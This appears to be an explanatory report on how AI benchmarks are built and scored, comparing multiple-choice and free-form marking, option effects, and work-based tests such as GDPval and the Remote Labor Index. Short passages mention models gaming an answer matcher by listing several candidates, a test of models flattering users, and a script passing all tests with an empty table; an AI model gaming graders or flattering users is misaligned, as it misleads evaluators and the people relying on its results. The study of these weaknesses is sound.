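The matcher can grade an answer without being able to solve the problem, because it has the reference answer. A model that judges without a reference has to be able to solve the problem itself, and it may accept a plausible mistake that it would also have made.

Chandak and colleagues tested the procedure on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose answers software can verify. They compared several ways of marking Qwen2.5-7B with that ground truth, using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

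π = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>),

where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which two markings agree and *P*<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a matcher of only 1.7 billion parameters. If each marking passed half the answers, these values would mean agreement on 63% and 98.5% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached only 0.72 as a judge without the reference answer.

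The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice because models answer inconsistently. The matcher and the ground truth both grade the same written answer, while the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt. But random inconsistency would produce errors in both directions, and 85% of the multiple-choice errors were passes on questions that the model got wrong without options.

Asking the model to judge every option separately as true or false gave nearly the right average, about 50% against 52%, but π was only 0.43. The method marked about the right number of questions as correct, but often not the ones the model could answer unaided. A nearly correct average can therefore be a poor guide to which topics a model can handle.

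Software cannot check free-form answers to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so two of the study's researchers marked model responses by hand. Even small recent language models, when used to judge whether a response matched the reference answer, agreed with a human marker nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other. On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions that suited free-form answers, scores were more than 20 percentage points lower without the multiple-choice options, and the best models in the study got about 60%. A benchmark that looks saturated in multiple-choice form can still show differences between models when they have to write their own answers.

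Rankings changed too. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA Diamond, while several of OpenAI's smaller models rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies optimise such models for chat, where users see only what the model writes.

Answer matching does not work for every multiple-choice question. Many depend on their options, as in "Which of the following is correct?" Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions they examined because each question needed a single answer. They removed many of the questions in law, history and psychology, so the lawyer would learn less from the converted MMLU-Pro than an engineer would. Translations, summaries and long documents have no single reference answer to match against.

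*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) objects that free-form testing moves the problem from the options to the marking, since model judges can be biased, inconsistent and open to manipulation. Much of the evidence for this concerns judges in general, and matching is an easier task. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used three matchers on short factual answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of 850 items. Manipulation is the more serious worry. The matching prompt allows a response to include additional correct answers, so a model might gain marks by naming several candidates. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and recommend reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the free-form score as a check.

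### Reasoning before and after the options

Raman and colleagues varied whether and when a model saw the answer options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, some of which they converted from free-form to multiple choice or the reverse. In the usual set-up, the model read the question and the options, then reasoned its way to a letter. In another, it never saw the options. In a two-stage version, it reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to name a letter immediately.

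Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without. The gap was larger for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. One exception was OpenAI's o3, which scored 77% without options, so its gap was at most 23 points. Some of the difference may come from strict marking, because a script rather than a matcher checked the free-form answers, and it rejected numbers whose extra decimal places were wrong.

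Part of any such gap is luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess. Raman and colleagues allow for this with a measure they call exploitation:

*E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub> × (*k* − 1)/*k*,

where *A*<sub>MC</sub> is accuracy with options, *A*<sub>FT</sub> is accuracy in free text and *k* is the number of options. The formula is easier to follow from the model's expected score. If a model knows a share *A*<sub>FT</sub> of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, it should get *A*<sub>FT</sub> + (1 − *A*<sub>FT</sub>)/*k* with options. *E* is its actual score minus that figure.

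If a model scores 90% on questions with four options and 60% on the same questions without them, guessing alone can't explain the difference. Blind guessing on the 40% it got wrong without options would add 10 points and bring it to 70%. The other 20 points must come from something else in the options.

"Exploitation" is a loaded term for those 20 points, because a model may have gained them in ways that good students also use. It may have used a stray cue, such as a missing unit, tested each option in an equation, or found an arithmetic error after its own result matched none of the options. Choosing the option closest to its own answer, as Gemma did with the entropy question, explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

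Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-form performance when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options, because they had already settled on an answer and only had to find it in the list. This method is hardest to apply to the models that need it most, because many reasoning models cannot choose an option without reasoning again. Raman and colleagues could use it on Qwen3 models, which let a tester switch off the reasoning before showing the options.

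Newer models show smaller gaps. Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same news questions with and without five answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA Diamond and compared 11 models. *ORQA* (2026) did the same with six-option questions about 480 tasks from various occupations. The table applies the formula to their results, using midpoints where a source gives a range.

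| Test | With options | Without options | Expected with blind guessing | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, average of six chatbots | 87% | 71% | 77% | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 63% | 3 points |
| GPQA Diamond, highest score | 91% | 77% | 83% | 8 points |
| Occupational questions, three leading models | 79% | 72% | 77% | 2 points |

Blind guessing would account for most of the drop in the GPQA average and in the occupational questions, so those drops are weak evidence that models use test-taking shortcuts. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because neither lucky guesses nor shortcuts are of use to her, and the lower score is the better guide to what the model will write for her. Even the lower score may understate the model's ability on some questions, since a question written for multiple choice can have several good answers once the options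 are removed.

### Which models gain most from the options?

Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models gained more from the answer options than other models did. The news study suggests the opposite. GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six chatbots, scored 22 points lower without options, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points lower. Weaker models know fewer answers and can guess on more questions, which alone should make their raw losses larger.

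Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured separately how much models gain from ruling out weak wrong options. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list and asked the model to match an answer to each question. Five four-option questions make a list of 20, with many options that are plausible answers to at least one of the questions. A model that recognises the right answer should score the same with the longer list, while one that relied on ruling out three weak options should do worse. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24.

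Eltahir and colleagues tested whether the longer list itself caused the losses by replacing the distractors with answers to unrelated questions. Every text model then scored at least as well on QuALITY as it had in ordinary multiple choice, so the plausible distractors had caused the losses. With the plausible distractors, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost about 1 point on MMLU-Pro but more than 7 on GPQA.

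These results are more consistent than they seem. In the pooled test the right answer is still listed, so a strong model can recognise it or work backwards from it, even if the model could not have produced the answer itself. Eltahir and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could, which removed much of the behaviour that Raman and colleagues studied. Weak models seem to benefit mostly from elimination and luck, and strong reasoning models from using the correct option to guide or check their work.

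Current models have mostly kept their rankings when the format changed. The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever matcher marked the answers, and the leading models in ORQA also kept their order. In the pooled tests, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 to 0.97 on the main text benchmarks, where 1 means no change. The shifts that Chandak and colleagues found came from a more mixed group of 17 models.

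However, no fixed adjustment converts a multiple-choice score into an open-ended one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that five models averaged 9.2 points more on MMLU with answer options than without them. On a test of whether models resist flattering the user, the gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for one of Anthropic's Opus models, so two models with the same multiple-choice score could behave very differently in conversation.

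### When none of the options is right

If a model solves a problem and then looks for its answer among the options, it should detect when that answer is missing. Several studies have tested this by removing the correct option.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer to 68 of them. All six models scored lower on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%.

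Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, because the medicine in the questions has not changed. However, the altered questions are also harder. In the original question, a doctor only needs to know that reassurance is better than the other options. To choose "None of the other answers", she has to be sure that every other option is wrong. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how much their scores would have dropped. The result is still a good reason to doubt that a MedQA score above 90% predicts how well a model will handle unfamiliar cases, especially for a model like Llama 3.3.

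The study also had no questions in which "None of the other answers" was present but wrong, so it could not show whether a model was avoiding that option in general. Raman and colleagues included both kinds. In their four-option questions, "none of the above" replaced the right answer a quarter of the time and a wrong answer the rest of the time. In the two-stage test, where models had already reasoned about the question, DeepSeek-R1 70B chose it 58% of the time when it was correct and 6% when it was wrong, so it used the option sensibly but too rarely. When models saw only the options, without the question, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the task as a trick.

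Later models are better at this but still make mistakes. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and announced a penalty for wrong choices. To separate this failure from ignorance, they looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%. A larger penalty made little difference. Telling models explicitly that there might be no valid option helped much more, reducing Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on such questions from about 31% to 9%.

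Performance also depends heavily on the material. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several models, including one from the GPT-6 family, on lists in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice. When the other choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected it 93% to 100% of the time. With plausible distractors, the rate was 79% to 88% for those from a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% for those from European Court of Human Rights cases. The last result suggests that if the employment lawyer asks which of three precedents supports her argument and none does, a model may well choose one anyway.

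### When the options lower the score

Options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. *BenchMarker* estimated that machine-written distractors were accidentally correct in 22% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 10% for the distractors in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the distractors is "does not change". A model that understands the physics has to choose between two right answers and may lose the mark.

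Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 75% on questions with at least two writing faults and 83% on the others. Removing the faulty questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, while removing questions with shortcuts left it unchanged. These are rough estimates, because language models identified the faults and agreed only moderately with human annotators. The results still suggest that careless writing distorts comparisons between models at least as much as the better-known shortcuts do.

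*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, shows that the multiple-choice format can help or hurt a model. Excluding partly correct answers, 19% of the results were right only in multiple choice and 6% were right only in free form. On one question, all five models gave the correct summary in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic, incorrect answer when given options.

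*ClinEdge* (2026), a clinical benchmark, gave seven models six real cases in both multiple-choice and free-form formats. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed in one format and failed in the other, and ten of those differences favoured free-form answers. Six of the ten came from a single case about a patient's neck, which all seven models answered correctly in free form but only one answered correctly with options. Without that case, multiple choice would have been slightly ahead, by six to four. Six cases are too few to show which format is easier in medicine, but they do show that a model can pass a case in one format and fail it in the other.

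Some models favour certain positions in the list of options, so moving the correct answer from A to C can change a model's choice even when nothing else has changed. Test designers can shuffle the options or rotate the position of the correct answer, as Suzgun and colleagues did. This stops a model from benefiting from its preference on average, but does not make its individual answers more stable. CircularEval is stricter and counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options, which reduces a blind guesser's chance on a four-option question from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) treats accuracy and sensitivity to order as separate properties and finds that they diverge, so two models with the same score may differ in how often their answers change when the options are reordered.

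## How does benchmark content differ from the work people are paid for?

To compare a benchmark with paid work, researchers need a description of work detailed enough to match against individual test items. Several recent studies use O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills involved in 1,016 occupations. Its entry for tax preparers, for example, includes computing the tax a client owes and completing the forms. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay data under the same occupation codes, so researchers can combine the two to see how many people do each kind of work and what they earn.

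### Where benchmark tasks fall in the job market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared these records with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that work in repeated steps with tools such as a web browser. To qualify, a benchmark needed an interactive environment and at least some tasks that resembled work. The 43 include SWE-bench, where models fix reported software faults; TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm; and GDPval, whose tasks come from professional work. Knowledge exams did not qualify, so these benchmarks ought to be closer to paid work than most.

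The researchers arranged the O\*NET records into two trees. One runs from 23 job families, such as legal work or management, down to occupations and their tasks. The other runs from four broad kinds of activity (taking in information, thinking, interacting with others and producing output) down to 41 specific ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the instructions for each benchmark task and picked every branch that applied. The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. The team sampled from the larger benchmarks until new tasks added almost no new branches, which left 10,288 tasks. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model on about 90% of them.

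Programming dominates the benchmarks, and by far the largest share of tasks belongs to the "computer and mathematical" job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other families also do most of their work on computers, but few benchmark tasks cover it. Management tasks are 88% digital but account for only 1.4% of benchmark tasks. The corresponding figures are 71% and 0.7% for architecture and engineering, and 70% and 0.3% for legal work. Benchmark content doesn't match pay either. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, reports that US employers pay computing and mathematical staff a total of $563.6 billion a year, less than they pay office and administrative staff ($869.8 billion) or managers ($1,326.3 billion).

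Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Their tasks cluster in "getting information" and "working with computers", which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters in it. These are ordinary shares, since the average across the 41 activities is 2.4%. Very few benchmark tasks cover other activities of similar size, especially those that involve dealing with people. The tasks also tend to be narrow, and 27% need only one skill.

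Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since benchmark builders favour tasks that they can specify in writing and check automatically. They add that it may matter less because software can do work in many other fields, so better programming may help there too. Not every benchmark needs to mirror the labour market, and programming tests serve a firm that wants a programming assistant well. The imbalance matters more to someone who takes a high average across agent benchmarks as a sign that a model can do office work in general, or to the employment lawyer, whose field supplies about one task in 300.

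Knowledge exams also cover subjects unevenly. About half of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics and computer science, though MMLU does have a section on professional law. Organisers could correct the imbalance by commissioning more questions about law or management, but a question on the right subject can still be very different from the work people do in that field.

### A tax question and a tax client

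Here is a tax question of the kind that an exam might contain:

*An unmarried taxpayer bought a house for $320,000 in 2016, lived in it until 2024 and then sold it for $600,000. How much of her gain is taxable under US federal law?*

The gain is $280,000. A single owner could exclude up to $250,000 of the gain on a main home, so the answer is $30,000. The question requires knowledge of the exclusion rule and two subtractions.

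Now suppose the taxpayer is a real client. In March 2025 she emails a tax preparer, saying she sold her house last year and asking whether she owes anything. She attaches the closing statement, where the preparer finds $33,000 in selling costs. He asks whether she ever used part of the house for business. She did, for three years, but she can't remember what she claimed for it. With her permission, he gets her old returns from her former accountant and finds that she deducted $9,000 in depreciation on her home office.

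Selling costs reduce the gain. Depreciation increases it, because the law subtracts the deductions from the purchase price:

$600,000 − $33,000 − ($320,000 − $9,000) = $256,000.

The exclusion covers all of the gain except the $9,000 that comes from depreciation, because the other $247,000 is under the limit. The client's taxable gain is therefore $9,000, less than a third of the answer to the exam question.

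She also remembers spending about $20,000 on a new kitchen, but has lost the receipts. That expense would reduce the gain further, but the exclusion already covers all of the gain except the depreciation, so the taxable amount would stay at $9,000. A good preparer notices this and doesn't charge her for time spent looking for receipts.

The arithmetic is little harder than in the exam. The main difference is that the person who wrote the exam question had already decided which facts were relevant, whereas the client would never have mentioned her home office because she did not know it mattered. The exam question also has one agreed answer, but two competent preparers might disagree about whether she used the room for business regularly enough to justify the deductions. The exam answer is not used again, while the client's figure goes into other forms, and she may have to defend it to the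 tax authorities years later. The preparer also has to explain the result, deal with her objections and get her signature, which the exam does not require.

A benchmark author could make the question harder by including the selling costs and the depreciation. The question would then test more tax law, and the correct answer would be $9,000. But the author would already have done the interview and found the old returns, so the model would not have to do either.

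Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, examined how much paid work a written exam can test. They took 2,058 core tasks from O\*NET, covering 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools each task needed and judged whether a practical exam could test it remotely. Only 149 tasks, or 7%, were suitable for a credible exam that used text alone and no tools. The percentage rests on one model's judgement, and many current tests do let models use tools, but it still suggests that written questions alone can't credibly test most of these tasks.

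A model then wrote practical exams for the suitable tasks, with invented documents, an answer key and a marking script. One prompt was for an exam on a tax preparer's calculations and forms. Such an exam is closer to the job than a short question, but the candidate receives the documents and a fixed answer format, and still has no client to interview.

### The organisation around the task

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty remains even when a worker has a clear goal, all the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty, which exams leave out, arises when the worker has to get these from other people. Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally easy. Working out employees' official start dates after a merger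 may take only simple arithmetic, but the facts can be spread over a handbook, a merger agreement, a benefits administrator and people who have left the company.

Their framework has four layers. The *structure of work* is the set of conditions a worker faces, which they divide into six dimensions. These conditions create *coordination requirements*. For example, the tax preparer has to obtain the old returns, reconcile them with what the client remembers and get her approval. *Governance mechanisms* are the ways an organisation handles these requirements, such as a checklist for client interviews or a rule that a senior colleague reviews every return. *Performance outcomes* include the quality of the return and whether the preparer filed on time, respected the client's confidentiality and left decisions to those entitled to make them. A preparer who filed the correct figure without the client's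 approval would have done the job badly, but would still score full marks against an answer key.

To see how often benchmarks include these conditions, the researchers collected 522 prominent ones from two public indices, conference papers that had received special recognition, and the documents that AI developers publish with their models. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the paper or web page describing each benchmark. For each dimension, the model recorded whether the text mentioned it anywhere, claimed it as part of the benchmark, or reported a separate measurement of it. Every "yes" required a supporting quotation. The table applies the six dimensions to the tax client and gives the number of benchmarks whose descriptions claim each one.

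| Dimension | In the tax client's case | Benchmarks claiming it |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | A colleague needs the federal figures to prepare the state return | 19 (4%) |
| Information structure | The former accountant holds the depreciation records | 66 (13%) |
| Authority structure | Only the client can approve the return | 27 (5%) |
| Temporal structure | The accountant must reply before the filing deadline | 34 (7%) |
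| Incentive structure | The client wants a low tax bill, and the preparer risks a penalty for an error | 44 (8%) |
| Environmental dynamism | A corrected closing statement arrives after the first draft | 45 (9%) |

Sixty per cent of the descriptions mentioned at least one dimension, but only 23% claimed one as part of the benchmark and 16% measured one separately. These figures slightly overstate what the benchmarks cover, because many include a dimension only in its simplest form. "Information structure" usually means that the model has to reconcile conflicting sources or question a simulated user. Only four benchmarks include colleagues who hold the knowledge that the model needs. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use real professional work but claim none of the six dimensions.

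Newer benchmarks claim a dimension more often. Only one of the 49 published before 2023 did so, compared with 42 of the 129 from the first ten months of 2026. Barres and colleagues also looked at 523 conference benchmarks about organisations or games, and 77% of those claimed at least one dimension. Researchers evidently can build such tests, but the best-known rankings make little use of them.

The survey's counts could be too low, because a benchmark's tasks may contain a condition that its paper never describes. When the researchers ran the same model again on 40 benchmarks, 94% of the tags for claims matched, so the model was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. Two of the researchers work for Mercor, which publishes benchmarks of professional work and so has some interest in finding older ones inadequate.

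The counts show that few prominent benchmarks would reveal whether models are bad at organisational work, not that models are bad at it. Some direct evidence comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service test whose lead author, Victor Barres, also worked on the survey. Success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini when they had to guide a simulated user through a problem instead of doing everything themselves. Both models date from 2025, so the size of the drop may be out of date, but the method is good because it changes the working conditions and leaves the underlying problem much the same.

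### Answers, work products and work samples

Even when a task comes from real work, the marking may cover only part of it. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose describing a benchmark by the activity it represents, the setting, the product the work should leave behind, and the part of that product the test checks. One of their examples is a question about US defence spending from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark that uses old Treasury bulletins. The model has to find monthly figures from 1940 and 1953 and adjust them for inflation, but only the final number counts. An analyst's manager would also want the sources and intermediate steps, so that somebody could check the result.

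The researchers also audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In each task, the content of the finished product depends on a source, such as a data file or the records in a ticketing system. The automatic tests compared all of that content with its source in 12 tasks, part of it in 10, and none of it in 3. For one task, the researchers wrote a script that never contacted the ticketing system and uploaded an empty table with only the column headings. The script passed all 14 tests, although nobody who needed the records would have accepted the file.

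Personnel psychologists have studied a way of assessing job applicants called the work-sample test, in which an applicant does a representative piece of the job, such as preparing a tax return from a folder of documents, and the employer judges the result. Hua and colleagues use this idea to distinguish two ways of supporting a claim about an AI's ability to do a job. If a benchmark's tasks come from a systematic list of what the job involves, and markers assess the resulting products, a score can be direct evidence of that ability. A simpler test can also be useful, but its users need separate evidence that its scores predict performance on the job.

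A work sample does not guarantee an accurate forecast of job performance either. Hua and colleagues cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland that found an average correlation of 0.26 between work-sample scores and job performance, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable measures of performance, where 1 would be a perfect match. An influential earlier estimate was 0.54. These figures come from people and may not carry over to AI models, but they suggest that a benchmark's resemblance to a job is a poor substitute for checking its scores against results in that job.

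### Knowledge as an input to the job

There is a good case for knowledge exams, even though they look little like work. The tax preparer asked about a home office because he knew that depreciation affects the exclusion. Someone who didn't know this could have conducted a friendly, well-organised interview and still filed the wrong figure. Most professional work requires knowledge, both to answer questions and to know which ones to ask. A model that does badly on tax law is therefore a risky choice for this client, even if it can look up rules online, because it may not realise that there is a rule to look up. A high score is less informative because it rules out only one cause of failure.

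Wang and colleagues regard the single-step tests they left out of their study as building blocks of longer jobs, and note that many fields with few agent benchmarks already have plenty of such tests. Simple tests also make it easier to find out why a model failed. If a model gives the tax client a wrong figure, it may not have known the rule, or it may never have asked about the office. A single mark for the whole job doesn't show which, but a direct question about depreciation can test whether the model knows the rule. Barres and colleagues accept that a test may have to hold organisational conditions constant to measure technical ability.

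The distinction between technical and organisational difficulty does not show that the abilities they require are unrelated. The models that are best at technically hard tasks may also be best at organisationally hard ones, and only scores from many models on both kinds of test can settle that.

How closely an exam resembles the job also depends on how a firm divides the work between the tax preparer and the model. If the preparer interviews the client, collects the records and gives the model a complete list of facts, the model's task closely resembles an exam question. The preparer still has to know enough tax law to tell whether the list is complete.

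## Do tests built from paid work fix the mismatch?

Several organisations have built work-based benchmarks, whose tasks come from paid work or closely imitate it. The model gets files and must produce a piece of work, rather than answer an exam question. Prominent examples are GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam. Their results look contradictory. In February 2026, the best model on GDPval matched or beat human experts in 74% of comparisons, but the best on the Remote Labor Index completed only 4% of the projects.

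### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product by an expert. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. To score a model, experts in the same occupation compare its product with the human one, both unlabelled, and choose the better one or call a tie. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks and reports its scores on those.

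The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also organised Humanity's Last Exam, built the *Remote Labor Index* from commissions that freelancers had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of these work samples from freelancers on Upwork, for an average of $41 each. The final 240 projects, which include product animations for earbuds and interior designs for an apartment, originally cost $633 on average. The model receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

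The APEX-Agents benchmark (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals and sells training data to AI laboratories. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers each spent five to ten days acting out a project, with one person playing the customer. Their emails, spreadsheets and reports became 33 simulated workplaces. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that a model can complete only by using the files in these workplaces. In one task, the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU privacy law. The experts also wrote a checklist of up to ten criteria for each task, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marks the answers against it.

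Agents' Last Exam covers the most fields. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 professionals to submit past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though 323 were awaiting a final quality check when the team described it. The model works on a virtual computer with the relevant professional software, and in most cases a script compares its output with a hidden reference. In a machining task, for example, the script may give marks for accuracy only if the cutting tool never collides with anything.

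| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person | Mean about 7 hours, median 4 | Mean 29 hours, median 11.5 | Mean under 2 hours | Days or weeks for the original projects |
| The model receives | Request and relevant files | Brief and relevant files | Request, office software and about 166 files, many irrelevant | Instructions, files and a virtual computer |
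| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Three trained evaluators | AI model with a checklist | Mostly scripts |
| A pass means | At least as good as the expert's product | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Every criterion met | Full marks |

### Scores since release

A score on any of these tests depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, files and repeated turns to complete a task. The February figures below come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review published by Epoch AI that covers all these tests except Agents' Last Exam.

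| Benchmark | In its paper | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 in its web app | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro with web search and a code tool | – |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, Manus, a commercial agent | 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code (July) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash in Mercor's scaffold | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 in Mercor's scaffold | – |
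| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 in Codex | – | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw (November) |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents figures predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what current models can do. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* tests newer models on the 220 public GDPval tasks, all in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rating in June 2026, at 1890. On this kind of scale, a model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison between them. Because the leaderboard compares models only with one another, its ratings can't be converted into a percentage of wins against human experts.

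On the Remote Labor Index, the best result rose from 6 projects out of 240 to 38. Part of the gain may come from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists the changes: up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor where needed, and a second agent that criticises each draft until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the other two new models had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The Center doesn't report results for any model under both the old and new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the models.

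The tasks in Agents' Last Exam have changed too. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard for the first version, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on 147 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 tasks, the same two models in the same scaffolds score 43.4% and 42.6%. The new selection of tasks raised both scores and reduced the gap between them from 4 points to 0.8. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by three tasks on the newer version.

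### Why the scores differ so much

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economic effects of AI, attributes the contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to the content and context of their tasks. Task length also seems a plausible explanation, since the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

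But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the four, and models score far lower on it than on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that took humans longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours. So task length matters within some kinds of work, but it doesn't explain the differences between these benchmarks well.

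GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar pass marks, since both require work at least as good as a professional's, so the pass mark alone can't account for a gap of 70 points. The kind of output explains more. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index leans towards 3D models, animation, video and sound, partly because its organisers left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. In the index's original tests, Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the models' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

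Partial credit does matter on the other two tests. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average but passed only 24.0% of the tasks, because missing one criterion means failing the task. On the newer version of Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% with partial credit and 45.9% without. The more useful figure depends on the job. A contract review that finds three of four problems still saves a lawyer some reading, whereas a company valuation with one wrong input may be useless.

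Mercor also made its tasks deliberately hard. Its contributors could run GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro on a draft task and revise the task after seeing the answers. Like the model check in Humanity's Last Exam, this lowers scores by an unknown amount compared with an ordinary sample of the same work. GDPval used a much milder filter, in which reviewers removed tasks that looked too simple.

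Poor tools may also hold the models back. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop they used, so they had to use free alternatives. Brand and Burnham suspect a similar problem in APEX-Agents, where the model has to manage 79 tools, many of them wrappers around standard Python libraries that it probably already knows how to use directly. Settings also affect scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of tool interfaces, states that its APEX-Agents scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses maximum reasoning effort and a newer set of tools.

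Agents' Last Exam shows roughly how large these effects are. With GPT-5.5, five scaffolds scored between 19.1% and 24.0%. With Claude Opus 4.7, scores ranged from 12.8% to 20.4%. These differences are big enough to reorder a leaderboard, but much smaller than the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one configuration, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, by cause. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which better tools would only partly fix. Agents tended to write improvised scripts even when a task called for specialist graphical software.

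### Epoch AI's assessment

Brand and Burnham object that all three benchmarks they reviewed consist of single-prompt tasks, in which the model reads one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. Real clients change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. Mercor tells its agents that they can't ask for help or clarification.

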